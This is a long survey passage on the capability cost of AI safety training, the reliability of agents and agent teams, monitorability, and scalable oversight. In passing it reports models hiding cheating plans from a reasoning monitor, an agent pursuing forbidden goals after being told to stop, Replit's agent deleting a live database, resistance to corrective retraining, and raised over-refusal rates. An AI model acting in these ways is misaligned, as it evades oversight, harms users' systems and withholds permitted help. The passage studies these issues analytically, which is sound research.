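This definition can understate or overstate the capability lost to safety training. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model scores 60 before safety training and 62 after it, but would have scored 66 if the developer had spent the same computing power on ordinary training. The before-and-after measure shows a 2-point gain, even though the model scores 4 points lower than it would have with ordinary training. A commenter on the essay *The case for a negative alignment tax* made this objection, arguing that money spent on alignment is a tax whenever it could have bought more capability elsewhere. The definition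 can also overstate the loss, because almost any extra training can make a model forget things. If training on 1,000 cooking recipes would have lowered the score from 60 to 55, and training on 1,000 safety examples lowers it to 54, the safety content accounts for only 1 point of the 6-point loss.

Safety training can make a model less capable because of its goal or because of the method used. A chemistry assistant that must not explain how to make nerve gas can't give that answer, however well its developers train it. If it also gets worse at algebra, a better method might avoid that loss. An experiment measures the loss under one method. If another method achieves the same safety with a smaller loss, the goal didn't require the difference, and it requires at most the loss that remains.

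### Training from human feedback

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, reported that modest interventions did not harm the performance of large models. A few months later, OpenAI found a loss and repaired much of it. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained GPT-3 in three steps:

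1. People wrote good answers to prompts, and the model learned to imitate them.
2. People ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict the rankings.
3. The language model practised on further prompts, with training that raised the chance of answers the reward model scored highly.

People preferred the resulting model's answers to the original GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original, which has 175 billion. But scores fell on four tests: two of reading comprehension, one of common-sense sentence completion, and one of French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues then mixed in some of GPT-3's original training, which was to predict ordinary text. Scores fell much less, and people still preferred the new model as strongly, so most of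 the original drop in scores came from the training method.

The new model had more training than the old one, which makes the comparison slightly uneven, but the extra training took only about 2% as much computing as GPT-3's original training. A larger limitation is that the goal was mainly to follow instructions. A model that does what its users ask is more useful almost by definition, so this experiment provides little evidence about goals that require a model to hold back.

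In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic trained models of several sizes to be both helpful and harmless, then averaged their scores on seven tests of knowledge and language. Small models got much worse. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better than before when they saw only the question, and as well as before when they also saw a few worked examples. Perhaps the training helped large models understand what kind of answer was needed, which the worked examples would have made clear anyway. Training for helpfulness and harmlessness also improved the programming of models already specialised in code.

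Bai and colleagues warned that researchers who studied only small models could draw the wrong conclusions about large ones. Their result also counts against a simple form of the scaling claim, because the loss in capability from safety training shrank as the models grew. They did find a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model trained only on judgments of helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and the reverse was also true. Larger reward models trained on both kinds of judgment handled the conflict better.

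*The case for a negative alignment tax* presents training from human feedback as a safety method that companies adopted because it made their products better. A commenter replied that the people who rate answers reward helpfulness as well as good behaviour, and that a model trained for helpfulness alone would probably be more capable. To test this, researchers would have to train a model for helpfulness alone, with the same amount of feedback, and compare it with one trained for both. The usual comparison is with a model that had no training from feedback, which combines a gain from helpfulness with a possible loss from harmlessness.

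The choice of reward also affects how much capability a model loses in safety training. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) tested a hand-designed reward that favoured relevant answers and varied by type of question. Removing either feature made the model lose more capability, and in one case the score on a collection of language tasks fell by about 12 percentage points.

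### Rewarding correct steps

In 2023 OpenAI claimed a *negative* alignment tax, meaning that a safer training method also improved performance. Its researchers compared two ways to train a model that judges solutions to mathematics problems. *Outcome supervision* trains the model on whether the final answer is right, and *process supervision* trains it on whether each step is right. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) argues that process supervision is safer because it rewards reasoning that people endorse, whereas a model trained only on outcomes may learn to exploit flaws in how its answers are marked.

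Process supervision also gave better results. When the judges had to pick the best of many attempts at each problem, the one trained on steps chose a correct solution for 78% of problems and the one trained on outcomes for 72%. But process supervision took more human labour. The judge trained on steps learned from about 800,000 human judgments of single steps, while a computer can check final answers with almost no human labour. The paper leaves open whether the result holds outside mathematics.

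The evidence since then is mixed. *The case for a negative alignment tax* cites OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024 that was more capable than its predecessor and much harder to trick into giving harmful answers. OpenAI has not published enough about o1's training to show that rewards for single steps were responsible. The Chinese company DeepSeek did describe how it trained its R1 model. It relied mainly on rewards for correct final answers and reported that judging each step had not been worth the extra computing. Rewarding steps can also backfire. In an experiment that Bowen Baker and colleagues described in 2025, OpenAI researchers penalised a model for writing down plans to cheat, and it learned to cheat without writing them down. The negative tax is therefore well supported for checking mathematics but not for safety in general.

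### Reasoning models that got worse at reasoning

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) report the largest losses. They trained s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. Every refusal came after the same short thought in one version and after a long chain of reasoning in the other. The table gives the average score on three tests of mathematics and science, and the share of 1,000 harmful questions that got a harmful answer.

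| Version of the model | Reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on reasoned refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that a tradeoff seems unavoidable when developers train a model to reason first and to be safe afterwards, but their results suggest that much of the loss in reasoning ability came from the safety training method. After training on short refusals, the model reasoned worse than it had before its reasoning training. A likely explanation is that 1,000 examples of stopping after one brief thought taught it to think briefly about everything, even problems that need longer reasoning.

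Another of their models, LIMO32B, is a clearer case. Training on the reasoned refusals lowered its score on graduate-level science questions from 49.5% to 41.4%, while its harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%. The model became no safer, so a gain in safety can't explain the loss. A third model, which had learned to reason from DeepSeek's R1, lost only 1 point. The reasoned refusals came from a related DeepSeek model, and Huang and colleagues guess that training on text similar to a model's own does less damage. But the third model also became only slightly safer, with harmful answers falling from 50.7% to 42.1%.

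The safety training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight processors, so the models before and after it required nearly the same amount of computation to train. The comparison doesn't include a model trained for the same time on harmless examples, which would show how much of the loss any brief retraining would cause.

### Protecting the capabilities

Several later methods try to make a model safer without harming its existing abilities. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one that finds the parameters most important for reasoning and freezes them during safety training. Another, *SAVeR²*, teaches a model to reason about safety, then picks training examples of moderate difficulty, and then rewards answers that pass automatic checks.

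A more mathematical approach is *orthogonal projection*. Each step of training moves the model's parameters by some amount in some direction, u. If moving along a direction c, of length 1, would change a capability, the developer subtracts that part of the step and applies the rest:

u′ = u − (u·c)c

If u = (3, 4) and c = (1, 0), the remaining step is (0, 4). The model still moves four units towards safety, and the capability stays as it was. If u = (4, 0.1), the remaining step is only (0, 0.1), so the method can hardly make the model safer. In Young's geometric theory, the tax rate in this case is close to 1. The method also protects only the capabilities that someone has measured. Even that protection is approximate, because a direction that is harmless for one small step may not be harmless over many.

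*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a slight loss of capability remained after earlier attempts to remove it, including *model merging*, which combines the parameters of the models from before and after alignment training. But the survey defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause, so its definition assumes that the loss is necessary. A slight loss remaining after several attempts is weak evidence that no method could remove it.

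### When reasoning weakens alignment

In the table above, harmful answers rose most, from 16.7% to 60.4%, when the model learned to reason, before the safety training. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied this reverse effect by giving harmful requests to four of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which users can run with or without written reasoning, and counting how often the models complied.

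| Model | Complied, reasoning off | Complied, reasoning on | Maths score, reasoning off | Maths score, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 15.4% | 22.9% | 8.3% | 35.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.8% | 15.7% | 15.0% | 43.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.6% | 23.1% | 11.7% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.4% | 14.1% | 41.7% | 42.1% |

All four models complied more often when they reasoned. Yan and colleagues found that long reasoning often focused on how to carry out the instruction well, such as by making a tutorial detailed, and didn't address whether the tutorial was harmful. But the model in the last row gained almost nothing in mathematics from reasoning, and its compliance rate still nearly doubled, which doesn't fit a simple exchange of safety for capability.

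They also trained eight models on school mathematics problems with written solutions, and the models' compliance with harmful requests rose by about 5 percentage points on average. To check whether the reasoning was responsible, they added a kind of control that *Safety Tax* lacks. They trained models on the same problems but had them copy out earlier text instead of solving anything, and compliance hardly changed.

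The quality of the reasoning made a large difference. Yan and colleagues had another model rewrite the solutions to include shortcuts, such as looking for easy confirmation of a first guess or following only part of an instruction. The final answers were still correct, but compliance rose in all eight models, by an average of 15 points. When they removed the shortcuts instead, compliance fell in five of the eight. A developer could therefore teach some models mathematics and make them safer at the same time. But cleaning the examples does not work reliably. Mixtral-8x7B, one of the other three models, complied 29 points more often even after training on the clean solutions.

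Part of the effect may arise inside the network. The neurons that mattered most for refusing harmful requests changed more during mathematical training than comparable neurons did, which suggests that reasoning and refusal rely on some of the same neurons.

Stronger reasoning doesn't have to make a model less safe overall. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a study by researchers at Huawei, tried to trick 32 models into harmful behaviour, and the three that resisted best were all reasoning models. Two came from OpenAI and one from Alibaba. The companies had also trained them differently in other ways, so the ranking doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, but it does show that a reasoning model can be among the safest tested.

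### An experiment at equal cost

The fairest comparison comes from OpenAI's 2026 experiment, reported in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues trained two copies of a model with the same amount of computing. One copy got only OpenAI's standard training. For the other, they replaced 5% of that training with realistic conversations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness, caution about irreversible harm and openness to correction.

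The second copy did better on 44 of 53 tests of alignment and benefit, and significantly worse on 3. Its average score across all 53 was 9 points higher. It also scored higher on all four capability tests.

| Test | Standard training | With 5% beneficial behaviour | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 71.5% | 76.2% | +2.2 to +7.1 |
| Competition mathematics | 66.2% | 71.0% | −1.1 to +10.7 |
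| Software engineering | 23.4% | 30.5% | +4.8 to +9.4 |
| Following instructions | 16.4% | 17.6% | −3.5 to +5.9 |

The gains in science and software are too large to result from the choice of test questions, but those in mathematics and instruction-following might be chance. If the result holds up, it is a negative tax even after counting the standard training that the model missed. It is unclear why changing 5% of the training would raise the software score by 7 points. The experiment compared one model of each kind, so luck in the training could have contributed, and other laboratories cannot easily repeat it because it depends on OpenAI's private data.

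The new model also refused more everyday requests, 2.7% compared with 1.5% for the standard model, or about 12 more refusals per 1,000 conversations. Some of these refusals may have been appropriate, but when the model refuses a harmless request, the user loses capability that none of the four tests measures. Refusals did not explain most of the improvement in alignment. When Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only cases where both models answered, the new model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

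### Automated researchers and a loose capability check

The alignment tax includes people's time, which AI systems may help save. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had teams of five AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The agents proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single processor and built on the results. Their best methods reduced all ten failures, including on tests the agents had never seen. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, so a team's full 48-hour run would cost about $960, not counting the processors.

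An automatic check rejected any method that clearly reduced a model's knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow precise instructions. Knowledge scores stayed level or rose in eight of the ten cases, and arithmetic scores did so in seven. But scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, with drops of 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

Those methods passed because the check used only 200 test questions and could detect only falls larger than about 11 to 13 points. Any one of the ten falls might be chance, but if scores were equally likely to rise or fall, ten independent results would all be falls only once in 1,024 times. These ten were not fully independent, because several started from the same model, but a real loss is still the best explanation. Chen and colleagues say that the check can rule out a collapse but not a smaller loss.

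The drops in instruction-following are also the size one would expect if the check was what limited them. The agents tried about 150 methods for each failure and competed only on safety, so they had no reason to preserve more instruction-following than the check required. A stricter check might have led them to methods that reduced instruction-following less, or it might have resulted in less safety, and this experiment doesn't show which. It compares each model with the same model before training, so it doesn't separate the effect of safety training from that of any other 30 minutes of training.

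### The monitorability tax

People can also monitor a reasoning model by reading its reasoning. *Monitorability* is how well a reader can tell from that text what the model is doing, for example whether it is cheating on a task. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A developer can often get the same performance from a large model with short reasoning or a smaller model with longer reasoning. The smaller model tends to be more monitorable but uses more computation in total. This extra computation is the *monitorability tax*.

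Suppose the large model needs 100 units of computing for a job and the smaller one needs 130 to do it equally well. The tax is then 30%, and it applies to every job, whereas the computing for training is used only once. This measure compares the computing needed for equal performance, so it avoids the question of what else the developer could have done with the extra computing. It also relates to control more directly than a refusal rate does, because a monitor can raise an alarm about behaviour that training failed to prevent.

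The extra computing needed to make a model's reasoning clear depends on the models available. None would be needed if a developer found a way to make short reasoning as clear as long reasoning. But if a model's reasoning stopped reflecting what it did, more computing would not help. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that their training for beneficial behaviour did not reduce monitorability, although OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra showed a reduction.

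### Safe answers and control

Most of these experiments measure safety by how a model responds to harmful requests. A model that refused every request would produce no harmful answers, but its operators would have no more power to direct it than before. A model can also refuse to help with a bomb and still continue a task after being told to stop. The agent that Li and colleagues tested, for instance, often kept working towards goals its instructions had forbidden.

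*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) offers a way to grade tests. A test gets 0 for steerability if it scores only the final output, and 2 if it checks whether a user can inspect, limit or redirect the process that produces it. By this standard, the count of harmful answers in *Safety Tax* would get 0. A separate scale covers whether a test measures how well the system helps people verify its answers, which matters when they could not have done the work themselves.

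Models may also behave better on tests than in use. Jagadeesh and colleagues addressed this by drawing 16 of their 53 tests from real conversations. The new model did better on 14 of them, but by an average of 3.6 points, compared with 9 points on the full set. Real conversations may leave less room for improvement, or the other tests may exaggerate the benefit.

The OpenAI model's resistance to harmful retraining could also be a problem for control. When researchers trained it to give dangerous medical advice, its score on a broad test of misalignment fell by 8 points, compared with 36 for a model from an earlier stage of training. This resistance is useful against attackers, but developers also retrain models to correct their own mistakes, and it might make those corrections harder. Jagadeesh and colleagues warn that training could lock in undesirable traits in the same way. To test control,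 researchers could give a model a mildly wrong trait and count how many examples its developers need to remove it.

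## Experiments on the reliability of AI agents and teams of agents

A firm that lets an AI agent issue refunds or edit code without supervision needs to know how often the agent succeeds, how consistently it behaves, and how bad its mistakes would be. Researchers have tested whether agents become more reliable as they become more capable, and whether many unreliable agents can form a reliable team, as von Neumann showed unreliable components can form a reliable circuit.

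### Four dimensions of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) draws on ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill. It divides reliability into four dimensions and measures them with twelve metrics.

| Dimension | What it covers | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether the agent behaves the same way each time it repeats a task | It approves a refund on three attempts and denies it on two |
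| Robustness | Whether it still works when conditions change slightly | It books the right flight for "Friday morning" and the wrong one for "Friday AM" |
| Predictability | Whether its confidence matches its results | It claims 90% confidence and is right 55% of the time |
| Safety | How often it breaks rules, and how much harm that does | It opens a customer's account without checking who is calling |

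Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 research tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. In τ-bench, the agent works for an airline and deals with simulated customers. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. They ran every task five times, then repeated the tests with reworded instructions, altered data formats and simulated tool failures.

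One of the metrics is *outcome consistency*. If an agent succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts at a task, its score for that task is

(2p − 1)²

An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1. The refund agent in the table approved the request three times out of five. If approval was correct, p = 0.6 and the score is (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04. The metric can distinguish between agents with the same accuracy. An agent that succeeds on exactly three of five attempts at every task scores 0.04 overall, while one that always succeeds at 60 tasks in 100 and always fails at the other 40 scores 1. With only five attempts per task, however, an agent with a 50% chance of success on each attempt would still score 0.2 on average, because some sets of five attempts would look consistent by luck.

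Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months. Overall reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on the research tasks. Some components of reliability improved much more than others.

| Measure | Change over 24 months of models |
|---|---|
| Calibration (average confidence matches average success) | Clear improvement |
| Safety | Far fewer broken rules in the newest models |
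| Robustness to tool failures and new data formats | Little room to improve, since most models already did well |
| Robustness to rewording | Modest improvement, with large differences between models |
| Discrimination (more confidence on tasks that succeed than on tasks that fail) | Better on airline tasks, no better or worse on research tasks |
| Consistency | Little improvement |

The difference between calibration and discrimination affects how much of an agent's work a firm can use. Suppose an agent gets 70 of 100 jobs right and reports 70% confidence in every one. It is perfectly calibrated, but someone has to check all 100 jobs to find the 30 bad ones. If it instead reported high confidence in exactly the 70 good jobs, the firm could use those unchecked and send 30 to a person. The agent's usable capability would be higher even though it was no better at the work.

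An agent can become less consistent by improving, which makes flat consistency less worrying. If an agent that used to fail a task on all five attempts now succeeds on three, its consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0.04. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. This is weak evidence that capability itself makes agents erratic. Models that reason before answering were generally more reliable than those that do not, although their reliability improved less than their accuracy.

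In response to the objection that a capable enough agent would be reliable anyway, Rabanser and colleagues agree that an agent that never failed would be perfectly consistent, but today's agents are far from that, and developers keep giving them harder tasks. They also argue that developers could have used their metrics to anticipate real failures, such as when Replit's coding agent deleted a live database despite instructions not to. However, they matched the metrics to the failures afterwards, which doesn't show that the tests would predict future failures.

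The study used one software setup for each set of tasks, and another language model judged whether agents had broken rules. The newest models it tested include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and developers have since released stronger ones. The study also measures something narrower than control, since none of its twelve metrics tests whether an agent stops when told to. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent could score well while pursuing goals its user did not intend.

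### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

The one advantage of an inconsistent agent is that voting can improve it. If an agent has a 60% chance of getting each refund decision right, and its errors are independent, a program can run it repeatedly on each decision until one answer leads by six votes. The result is right about 92% of the time and takes about 25 attempts per decision. Voting can't help an agent that always gets the same 40 decisions in 100 wrong, because every attempt would repeat the mistake. The program also has to finish the vote before issuing a refund, because refunds are hard to reverse.

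*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), by Alexander Hägele and colleagues, measures how much of a model's error comes from *bias* and how much from *variance*. Suppose the correct total of a bill is £100. If a model always answers £110, its error is all bias. If it answers £90 half the time and £110 the other half, it is right on average, so its error is all variance. The average squared error is the same in both cases. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance the model's *incoherence*, which is 0% in the first case and 100% in the second.

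Hägele and colleagues found that failures became more incoherent as models spent longer reasoning or acting, in every task and frontier model they measured. The effect of model size varied by experiment, but in several settings larger models were more incoherent. They infer that future failures on long tasks may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

Incoherence can rise while a model gets better, because it measures the share of error that comes from variance. If bias contributes 60 units of error and variance 40, incoherence is 40%. If a larger model cuts these to 10 and 20, incoherence rises to 67%, although total error has fallen from 100 to 30. Redundancy is more useful when variance makes up a larger share of the error, because repeated attempts can average it out. But many long tasks can't be repeated, such as an agent's week-long negotiation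 with a supplier.

The finding is also limited evidence about deception. A model whose failures were nearly all erratic could still pursue a hidden aim consistently in the remaining few, and those few might cause most of the harm.

### A million moves without an error

The clearest success for redundancy in language models is the million-step run by Meyerson and colleagues. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take at least 1,048,575. In earlier experiments, leading models that wrote out the whole solution alone usually managed five or six disks, or up to 63 moves, and almost always failed beyond that.

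Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that does not do extended reasoning before it answers. Each copy received the rules, the previous move, the positions of all the disks and a strategy with two instructions:

- If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise.
- If it did, make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk.

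Each copy answered with the next move and the resulting positions. An ordinary program threw away any answer that was longer than 750 tokens (words or pieces of words) or in the wrong format. It collected answers until one led by three votes, accepted that answer, and passed the new positions to the next set of copies. The system made every move correctly.

A lead of three was about what the task needed. About one in 1,000 of the model's shorter answers was wrong. If those errors were independent, a system that accepted the first answer would make about 1,000 mistakes in a million moves. A lead of two would reduce that to about one mistake, and a lead of three to about one mistake per thousand complete runs.

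The errors were not fully independent. Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested the model twice on the same 10,000 sample moves and found none that it got wrong both times, but a sample of that size would miss a problem affecting one move in 100,000 about 90% of the time. In the full run, when they counted overlong and badly formatted answers, the first two answers were both wrong on many more moves than the one or two expected by chance. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time. Such long answers were too rare to affect average accuracy much, so discarding suspect answers helped mainly by removing some of the shared errors.

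It didn't remove all of them. Move 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues published for this move, the model read a list of disks from the wrong end, so it mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one. Two of these answers contained the same illegal move but wrote the resulting positions differently, so the program counted them as different answers. This split the wrong votes and helped the right answer win. On a task with simpler answers, such as yes or no, the same misreading would have given all the wrong votes to one answer.

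The run met most of the conditions for building a reliable whole from unreliable parts. The task was already divided into steps, each with one correct answer, and a program could compare the answers given. The right answer was far more likely than any wrong one at nearly every step, and the program that counted the votes made no mistakes. Each set of positions also contained everything the next copy needed. Few real projects meet these conditions. Somebody had also worked out the strategy beforehand, and a short ordinary program can solve the puzzle perfectly. In Meyerson and colleagues' preliminary trials with multiplication, where agents also had to divide the problem themselves, voting raised the success rate to 100% for five-digit numbers and 95% for six-digit ones.

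One perfect run of a million moves gives 95% confidence that the system's error rate on such moves is below about one in 350,000. A system with that error rate would make about three mistakes in its next million moves, so a second run would probably fail. The stronger claim that a second run would almost certainly succeed depends on the voting formula, and therefore on how rare shared errors are.

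### When a team does better than one agent

Most teams of agents divide a job into roles and exchange messages in ordinary language, rather than voting on tiny steps. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared such teams with single agents in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. Each arrangement had the same tools and the same maximum number of turns in total, so each member of a team had fewer turns than an agent working alone. The table gives the average success rates on the set of tasks where teams helped most and the set where they helped least.

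| Structure | Financial analysis | Planning in the game Minecraft |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 35% | 57% |
| Separate agents, with their answers simply joined together | 55% | 17% |
| A coordinator who directs the others | 63% | 28% |
| Agents who debate until they agree | 61% | 33% |
| A coordinator, with some direct talk between agents | 60% | 35% |

Using a team lowered performance by an average of 0.3% across all six sets of tasks. The financial tasks suited teams because one agent could study news about regulation while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. The Minecraft tasks were short sequences in which each action depended on the last. To build a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and made the wall. The team had one agent research the recipe and another check an inventory that every agent could already see, and they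 used up their turns sending each other messages about this work.

The Towers of Hanoi also requires a strict sequence of steps, and dividing those steps among agents worked. Meyerson and colleagues gave each copy of the model a complete step and all the information it needed, and took as many votes on each step as necessary. The Minecraft teams split a small job between agents who each knew only part of it, and had no extra turns to make up for those spent on messages. So a sequential task can still suit many agents if the information passed between steps is small and exact.

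This study is also known for finding that separate agents "amplify" errors 17.2 times, while a coordinator limits this to 4.4 times. These figures are estimates of how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the text the agents produced. Actual failure rates differed much less. Single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks and separate agents on 63.0%, or about 1.2 times as often. When Kim, Gu and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams, such as how efficiently they used their turns, error amplification no longer had a statistically significant effect on performance.

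The setup with separate agents did not test redundancy either, because the program that combined their answers did not compare them or take a vote. It therefore had no way to remove an error that only one agent had made. Von Neumann's circuits would also have failed if he had combined their outputs without a majority component.

Teams helped less when the model was already good at the task. Once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, adding others tended to lower the score. On a set of software-repair tasks, single agents succeeded 52.2% of the time and teams with a coordinator 50.6%. Each combination faced only 20 tasks, so the difference could easily be chance. For a developer who wanted a coordinator for control, to inspect work before it takes effect, this would be a small loss in performance. On the Minecraft tasks, however, the same arrangement halved the success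 rate. Teams with a coordinator also used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. The study did not measure whether any of the teams were easier to correct or stop.

### How mistakes spread

Agents who read each other's messages can also pass on mistakes. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models this like the spread of a disease. In each round, an agent picks up an error from a connected agent at rate β, and agents correct their errors at rate δ. While errors are still rare, they multiply if

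βρ > δ

where ρ is a measure of how densely the team is connected (the largest eigenvalue of its connection matrix). If every agent has the same number of connections, ρ is that number.

Suppose β is 0.05 and δ is 0.2. In a team of four where everyone talks to everyone, each agent has three connections, so βρ is 0.15, which is less than δ, and an error tends to die out. In a team of ten, each agent has nine connections and βρ is 0.45. The number of affected agents then grows by about 25% a round at first, even though each agent is as careful as before. If each agent talked to only three others, βρ would stay at 0.15 for a team of any size. A team can therefore grow without becoming harder to keep correct if its designers limit each agent's connections. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik's proof about networks of checks requires a similar limit.

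In the *From Spark to Fire* experiments, errors soon reached most of the team when it was highly connected or had a central hub, and they built up more slowly in decentralised teams. Kim, Gu and colleagues found signs of the opposite, with less wasted work under a coordinator than in a debate. A likely reason for the difference is that a hub may check each message before passing it on, which raises δ, or only relay messages, in which case one mistake at the hub reaches everybody in the next round.

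### Models that make the same mistakes

Using different models does not eliminate shared errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong answers would have produced agreement a third of the time. On a second set, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

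Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models shared more errors if they came from the same company or had the same basic design. Even after accounting for these factors, they found that the more accurate two models were, the more often their remaining mistakes coincided, including when different companies had built them.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Its measure of similarity accounts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. For example, two models that each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly would give the same answer about 81% of the time even if their errors were unrelated. If they actually agree on 90% of questions, a measure of this kind puts them 46% of the way from chance agreement to perfect agreement.

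Wrong answer keys might explain part of the trend. If 2% of a test's questions have the wrong answer marked as correct, these account for at most a twentieth of the errors of a model that is marked wrong on 40% of the questions, but up to a quarter of the errors of a model that is marked wrong on 8%. Another good model would be marked wrong on most of the same miskeyed questions, because it would also give the right answer. Wrong answer keys can't easily explain a third result from Kim, Garg and colleagues, who had 20 models rate how well job applicants' CVs matched job descriptions. More accurate models again deviated from human ratings in more similar ways, though such ratings are partly a matter of taste.

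The trend makes AI checkers less effective, but it doesn't necessarily mean that more errors get through. Suppose an older model makes 40 errors in 100 answers and a second model, acting as checker, makes the same mistake in 10 of them, so it detects the other 30. A newer model makes 8 errors in 100 answers and a newer checker shares 5 of them, so it detects only 3. The newer checker misses most errors instead of a quarter of them, but the number missed falls from 10 to 5. A firm that still assumes the old 75% detection rate could trust the answers that pass too much.

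Kim, Garg and colleagues also measured how accurately one model marks another's answers. The judge overrated weaker models, especially those from its own company, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself. It underrated stronger models because it marked down correct answers to questions it had got wrong. Training a model on such a judge's scores would therefore reward it for matching the judge's mistakes.

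*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, an October 2026 benchmark, shows how shared errors affect a majority vote. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, which the paper takes as a sign that the group "knows" the answer. That figure means little by itself, because if the questions had four options, 15 random guesses would include at least one correct answer 98.7% of the time.

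The comparison with the best model also puts voting at a disadvantage, because weaker models had equal votes and nobody can be sure which model is best until the answers are marked. But the result does show that the most important condition did not hold. On many of the questions the vote lost, the most popular answer must have been wrong, and adding similar models would have made that wrong answer win more reliably. Knight and Leveson's student programs also shared errors, but a majority vote among them still removed most failures.

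### Checkers that are weaker than what they check

Proof checkers avoid this problem, because they reject an invalid proof however many models make the same mistake. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik cite Hilbert, a system in which agents in four roles work with the Lean proof checker. Hilbert solved 99.2% of miniF2F, a set of mathematics problems written for proof software. These are nearly ideal conditions for composing agents, and the approach covers only work that people can state formally.

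For other work, the checker has to be a person or another model, and it may be less capable than the system it oversees. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues studied this gap by having models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or out-argue an opponent. They measured ability on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player with a 400-point lead should score about ten times as much as its opponent. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed at a 400-point gap if people could use a chain of overseers, each checking the next stronger one. The estimates were 52% for debates, 14% for the deception game Mafia, 10% for finding a flaw hidden in a program and 9% for a war game, and success fell further as the gap widened. These figures support the scaling claim for overseers who fall behind, since keeping success constant would mean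 improving the overseer as fast as the system. The form of oversight also matters, since the estimated success rate was more than five times as high for debates as for the war game. The estimates come from curves fitted to today's models in simple games, and a real overseer might have help that the games leave out, such as a log the opponent can't alter or the power to refuse any program it doesn't understand.

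## What AI developers gave up for control in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic restricted, delayed or cancelled several advanced models and paused some of their training to control them better. Unlike most experiments, these decisions affected products that customers were waiting for and that rivals could overtake. For the sake of control, a company may withhold a capability its model already has, deliver it later, or spend more to produce it. The table shows which of these losses each of the main decisions involved.

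| Decision | Capability withheld | Delay | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first training pause, announced in August | No lasting loss reported | Two weeks, and longer for the largest training run | Rebuilding research systems and monitoring them |
| Anthropic's first pause, described in August | No lasting loss reported | Several weeks for higher-risk training | 150 engineers moved to security |
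| GPT-6 Astra, released in September | Advanced cyber abilities, for most users | Several weeks | Monitoring whenever the model uses tools |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, cancelled in September | The whole model | No new release date | Training that produced no product |
| OpenAI's second training pause, in September | Live internet access during training | 11 days | Computing spent on attacking its own defences |
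| Anthropic's delay, announced in November | General release of new advanced models | Six weeks before training the next model | Staff moved to safety, and new secure computing systems |

### GPT-6 Astra

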